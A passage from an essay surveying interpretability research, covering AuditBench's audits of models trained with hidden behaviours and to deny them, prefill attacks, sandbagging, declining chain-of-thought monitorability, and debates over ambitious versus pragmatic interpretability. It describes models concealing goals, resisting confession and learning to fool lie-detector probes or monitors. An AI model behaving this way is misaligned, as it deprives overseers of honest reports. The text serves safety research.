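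Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained models to act on information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, gave advice suited to a woman but wouldn't admit to knowing the user's gender. They then tried to extract the secret with both black-box and white-box methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes prefill attacks as the state of the art for this task.

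Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared many more tools in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing the behaviour, and they trained the models not to confess using either a milder or a stronger method. Combining these options gave 56 models.

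An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

| Extra tool | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with helper model | No | 53.2% |
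| Prefilling, with helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Four white-box tools, average | Yes | about 38.5% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three black-box tools, no helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The four white-box tools are SAEs, a second kind of steering vector, the logit lens (which converts activations partway through the model into predicted words), and activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations). Sheshadri and colleagues report white-box averages separately for each group of models, so the 38.5% figure is an estimate from those averages.

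The three best tools are all black-box, but they are also the only ones with a helper, a second language model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once. Without it, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often didn't use them, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried it. Most of the white-box tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts, though the researchers had built several stages of filtering to make the output of the SAEs and oracles readable. Among tools without a helper, the white-box ones other than honesty steering did slightly better than the black-box ones. The helper greatly improved the black-box tools, but the benchmark did not test one with a white-box tool.

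The top score also partly reflects how the researchers made the models. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text, which suits a model trained on documents about its own behaviour. It succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with milder training against confession and 82.6% of the time on those with stronger training. The overall rate was 58.0%, which implies about 31% for the models trained on conversations. A developer looking for a goal that emerged by accident won't have documents that describe it.

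How much white-box tools helped also depended on how the model was trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but made little difference on conversation-trained models with the same milder training. They did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than plain chat on models with the stronger training. No tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with the stronger training.

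SAEs did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose features pointed it towards AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with prefilling and a helper. This model was one of 12 on which the researchers had developed their tools. In another case, the SAEs surfaced a feature about the format of programming problems, a strong clue that the model was faking its solutions to coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. The agent sometimes failed to follow up on black-box evidence too. Better agents might get more out of every tool, which could change the ranking.

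Black-box methods don't always perform best. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly to hide what they can do. They also cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting baselines did. But narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, and goals that form gradually over ordinary training may be harder to spot.

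### Whether black-box success will last

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that prefill attacks work because current models don't check for them. The commenter said more capable models will detect that someone else wrote the start of their answer, so success on current models is weak evidence about future ones. They proposed making a model organism that has information about prefill attacks, from its prompt or training, and using it to compare prefilling with white-box methods. They also thought researchers developing methods should rely more on model organisms in general, because future systems will differ from current ones in ways that can be imitated now.

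Nanda replied that his doubts were about exploring model organisms freely, and he was happy with one built to test a specific, expected property. When a real model already shows the problem, as Sonnet 4.5 did with evaluation awareness, he much preferred to use that model. The commenter agreed about exploration but still wanted more work on methods to use artificial models. For prefills, the commenter's proposal seems right. It also meets Nanda's condition, because it tests one narrow property that current models may not yet show strongly.

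AuditBench is a partial version of that experiment, because its training against confession used prompts and prefills that had previously worked. This training made the models harder to audit, but it didn't make white-box tools the better choice, because they got worse too and text completion still worked on document-trained models. If black-box methods stop working on a future model, developers can't assume that existing white-box methods will work.

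The chain of thought may become less useful even if the model isn't deliberately hiding anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. Better base models and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

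The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

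The shutdown investigation would be harder on a model without readable reasoning, because the team got the idea of conflicting orders by reading Gemini's. They could still edit the prompt and count how often the model complied, but they would need another source of hypotheses. SAEs and activation oracles might supply them, though the AuditBench agent often failed to turn clues from these tools into the right guess.

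Less written reasoning could make one part of white-box work easier. Most current tools study a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Google DeepMind estimates that a model with 50 layers can take about 100 sequential steps in one pass, against about 100,000 over a 1,000-token chain of thought. Long written reasoning is therefore difficult to study with these tools, which are better suited to problems the model solves in one pass. Models that reason at length in vectors instead of words would be harder to study, because their computation would be long and would not produce readable text. The DeepMind team considers finding a way to translate such reasoning into language a high priority, but it isn't sure which of today's experimental models resemble the ones developers will eventually use. For now, UK AISI judges that no other method can fully replace visible reasoning.

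## The case for full understanding of networks, and the replies

Four days after the DeepMind team published its advice, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal the team had given up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao, writing for himself and not his team, argued that researchers should still try to fully understand how neural networks work. People in the field call this ambitious interpretability.

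### What full understanding would add

Gao first argues that a model's behaviour often fits several explanations, especially when the question is whether the model is scheming. He compares experiments on behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a patchy and sometimes misleading picture. A proper debugger shows the program's state as it runs, and programmers who switch to one often find they had made several wrong assumptions.

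The shutdown investigation left a gap of this kind, because its experiments couldn't distinguish confusion over conflicting orders from a more general drive. Someone who fully understood Gemini's computation could presumably tell which explanation was right. But nobody understands any frontier model this fully, so the argument shows why full understanding would be valuable but not whether it is achievable.

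His second argument concerns future systems, which he expects to be very different from current models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. An explanation might still apply to a new system, or at least let them see that the method is about to fail.

The DeepMind team replies in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a radical change in AI would undermine nearly all experimental safety research. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to today's language models if they arrive soon. It also doubts that researchers can guess which basic findings will transfer, though it suggests favouring topics that have stayed relevant for years, such as superposition, the idea that networks pack more concepts into their activations than the activations have dimensions. Within a year, as described below, a prominent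 researcher was arguing that the field had misread the main evidence for superposition. This supports the team's doubts about guessing but weakens superposition as an example of a lasting topic.

### Measuring understanding

Gao thinks researchers can measure ambitious work well enough to guide it, and he proposes two kinds of measure. One is feature quality. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real activations in the model with the predicted ones. If the explanation is good, the model should perform as well as before. This test is harder than the labelling tests, where partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones, because mistakes in the explanation can damage the model's output.

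The other is circuit faithfulness. A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that together produce some behaviour, and it is faithful if those parts are necessary and sufficient. Researchers can test sufficiency by fixing everything outside the circuit at its average value and checking whether the behaviour survives. If they average over prompts for the same task, the fixed values still contain whatever those prompts have in common, which may help the circuit. Averaging over the whole range of training text removes much of that help. A stricter test, called causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies this should make no difference.

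Gao's main evidence of progress is his team's work on sparse circuits, in which they train models with most weights set to zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. He compares the results with a 2022 study of how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. The circuit in that study had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 in total, and the study offered no explanation of the MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of similar complexity. These circuits also pass the sufficiency test with averages from the whole training distribution, and Gao reports that a day's work is often enough to understand one completely.

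The comparison favors the sparse circuits because the 2022 researchers explained an existing model, while Gao's team trained new ones to be easy to explain. Gao acknowledges this but guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models. He also says neurons picked at random from a sparse model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. He does not expect this approach to scale to frontier models by itself. In the nearer term, he hopes for an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which could teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. The DeepMind team sees no sign that such techniques will become cheap enough for frontier models.

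Gao also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. He concludes that the field should start with weaker measures and work up to stricter ones, and give more credit for rigour. The DeepMind team would rather judge ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks than by approximation error. This renews the worry that using black-box baselines will discourage work on understanding, since a correct explanation may not beat any of them.

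It seems fairer to judge an explanation by whether it passes a faithfulness test, which is close to the team's own rule that an explanation should predict something non-trivial. A comparison with baselines becomes necessary once someone claims that the explanation, or the method that produced it, is useful for safety, and sparse circuits have not reached that point.

### Whether a person could understand a whole model

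A commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" would mean. It might mean that one person could answer any question about a model, but the commenter thought this was impossible because a model absorbs too much detail about the world for one person to keep in mind. Perhaps the person could take one question at a time and look up the relevant parts of the model. But to be certain of an answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which requires knowing the whole model.

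That leaves good but imperfect explanations, which the commenter saw no reason to call ambitious rather than pragmatic. Even these are hard to get because of self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled part was doing.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more hopeful. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and that biologists are not daunted by their task. But biologists have achieved a great deal without a complete account of any animal, which fits the commenter's view at least as well as it fits Potts's.

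The commenter argues convincingly against certainty about a large model, but less convincingly for merging the two programmes. A researcher who keeps demanding more faithful explanations will choose different projects from one who stops when a task is solved. The commenter liked most of the ambitious projects, thought many of them more likely to apply to very different future systems, and suspected that the two sides might not disagree much about what to do.

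### Signals that teach a model to hide

Another commenter on the post gave a reason to want more than a useful signal. A model trained to lower its score on a lie detector can do so by lying less or by lying in a way that the detector misses. The more pressure developers apply, the more they encourage the second. Using the detector only to choose between finished models applies less pressure than training against it, but the problem remains. The commenter argued that deeper understanding would let developers find and correct the cause of the lying, and might give them a signal that is harder to evade.

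Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has a partial answer. According to its *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, simply training a model against a probe does teach the model to fool the probe. Goodfire instead rewarded a model during reinforcement learning using a hallucination probe run on a frozen copy of the model. Because the probe never reads the activations of the model in training, that model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. Goodfire reports that this held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations when applied to the trained model.

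This is encouraging for hallucinations, where the model is not trying to defeat its monitor, but a scheming model might learn to write text that looks innocent to the frozen copy. Goodfire also recognises that using interpretability in training may make it less reliable as an independent check, and suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another.

The concealment objection therefore limits how much developers can rely on any one signal. It doesn't yet favour ambitious work, because problems can also stay hidden in whatever an incomplete explanation leaves out. Ambitious work has the promised advantage only when understanding is nearly complete, or at least complete enough to repair the cause.

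### Curiosity and plans for impact

Some critics object more to the DeepMind team's habit of starting with a plan than to its measures. In *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, tells a story about the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice. By 1600 they were making spectacles, which were very useful. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and impressed the Venetian Senate by showing them ships fifty miles away. He then turned the telescope to the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter.

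Bau thinks AI has created a similar opportunity. Humans used to be the only example of rational thought, and researchers now have a second one they can take apart, so they can run experiments on old questions about belief and meaning. He doesn't reject practical work, but he considers lie detection less important than using interpretability to teach people things that AI systems have learned and humans have not.

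A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long thought about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The story also depends on spectacle-makers, who developed the lenses for a practical purpose, so it supports both kinds of work.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made a more general version of the argument in a comment on the DeepMind post. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. He later distinguished scientific approaches to alignment, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, from engineering approaches. He thought pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering but could drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. For instance, work on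 evaluation awareness could help fix a model or merely help demonstrate that it is dangerous. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, which can reduce the risk substantially.

The DeepMind team grants that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration and wants some of the field to pursue it, though it says its members disagree about how much to do. It thinks an additional researcher should probably be pragmatic, because curiosity-driven science already attracts more people than its value justifies. Newton and Darwin are weak evidence against this, since nobody remembers the curious people whose projects led nowhere. But the claim depends on how many researchers already do each kind of work, and the team admits it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

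The distribution of researchers has also changed. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. He cites the need to investigate real misbehaviour by deployed models, and evidence that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. These reasons concern urgency and don't show that full understanding is impossible. But with two of the leading teams now working pragmatically, the case for moving the next researcher in the same direction is weaker than it was in 2025.

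One critic, who had left interpretability out of the 2021 research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, thought the pivot had come years too late and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". They blamed a culture of "genius worship" for keeping one approach dominant for so long. The DeepMind team partly agrees about the delay, saying it would have learned faster in 2024 if it had tested SAEs on proxy tasks. However, some of the problems it now works on barely existed earlier. For example, it notes that evaluation awareness was mostly theoretical before 2025. Someone who had abandoned model internals in 2021 would also have missed low-compute probes and steering, which are among the pivot's best examples.

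### AI systems that explain other models

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt criticises pragmatic work for neglecting how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones, and ambitious work for being indirect and possibly impossible. He proposes training AI assistants to do the interpreting. Developers would choose a task that requires knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting the effect of disabling certain neurons, and train an assistant on a huge number of examples.

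His team's Predictive Concept Decoders are a first attempt. An encoder reads a model's activations and compresses them into a short list of active concepts. A separate decoder receives only this list and predicts the model's behaviour. The team trains the pair on activations and outputs from web text, then fine-tunes the system to answer a user's questions. Because the decoder gets information about the activations only through the list, a person can inspect what an answer was based on.

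Steinhardt argues that this approach is ambitious because a good enough assistant would have to understand the whole model, and pragmatic because people can check its answers. More data and computing power should improve it. He says the system solved several concrete tasks, but his post gives no scores or comparisons with baselines. An assistant could also understand a model without people understanding it, and Steinhardt wants to narrow this gap by rewarding assistants for claims that humans can test.

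Other explainers use a language model to describe activations in ordinary language, without such a list. One kind is activation oracles, which were among the white-box tools that helped only slightly on average in AuditBench. Another is natural language autoencoders. Their developers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the explainer might add its own inferences and describe structure that isn't there.

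This is a serious flaw for monitoring. An explainer's report that a model was thinking about being tested may be based on the activations or inferred from the situation. Researchers could check by removing the supposed thought from the activations and seeing whether both the explanation and the model's behaviour change. Until an explanation passes such a check, it is safer to treat it as a hypothesis, much as the DeepMind team treated Gemini's chain of thought.

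### New evidence about neurons

In 2026 it became easier to test experimentally whether full understanding is feasible. Some of the evidence is discouraging, because small size alone evidently doesn't make a network easy to explain. The January post *AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters* presents networks far smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters.

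Other researchers have found that individual neurons are easier to understand than most of the field believed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features. In October, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find the original evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, including an image-model neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks that he and others misread that evidence.

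According to Cammarata, a neuron that seems to detect a mixture of things has usually expanded from one thing to related ones as it learned. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained the image model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

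Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative values count separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2–4%. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but both the models and the tools have changed since then.

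Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, provided support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

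If these findings hold, researchers may be able to study neurons directly and avoid the errors that SAEs introduce. That would remove one of the obstacles that led the DeepMind team to give up on near-complete reverse-engineering, but self-repair would remain, as would the difficulty of following a computation through long chains of thought and many tool calls. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still have to work out how thousands of them produce an answer together.

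Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In one test, they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons (about 7.8%) in selected parts of a Qwen model, and the model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Each neuron could therefore be readable while the full explanation of a single token keeps getting longer.

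Other researchers were also cautious. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, records that Potts considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that no one can explain even 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Cammarata himself accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

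Neurons have already done reasonably well on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without training a new tool or collecting labels. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They detected harmful text better than keyword search did but, like SAE features, usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
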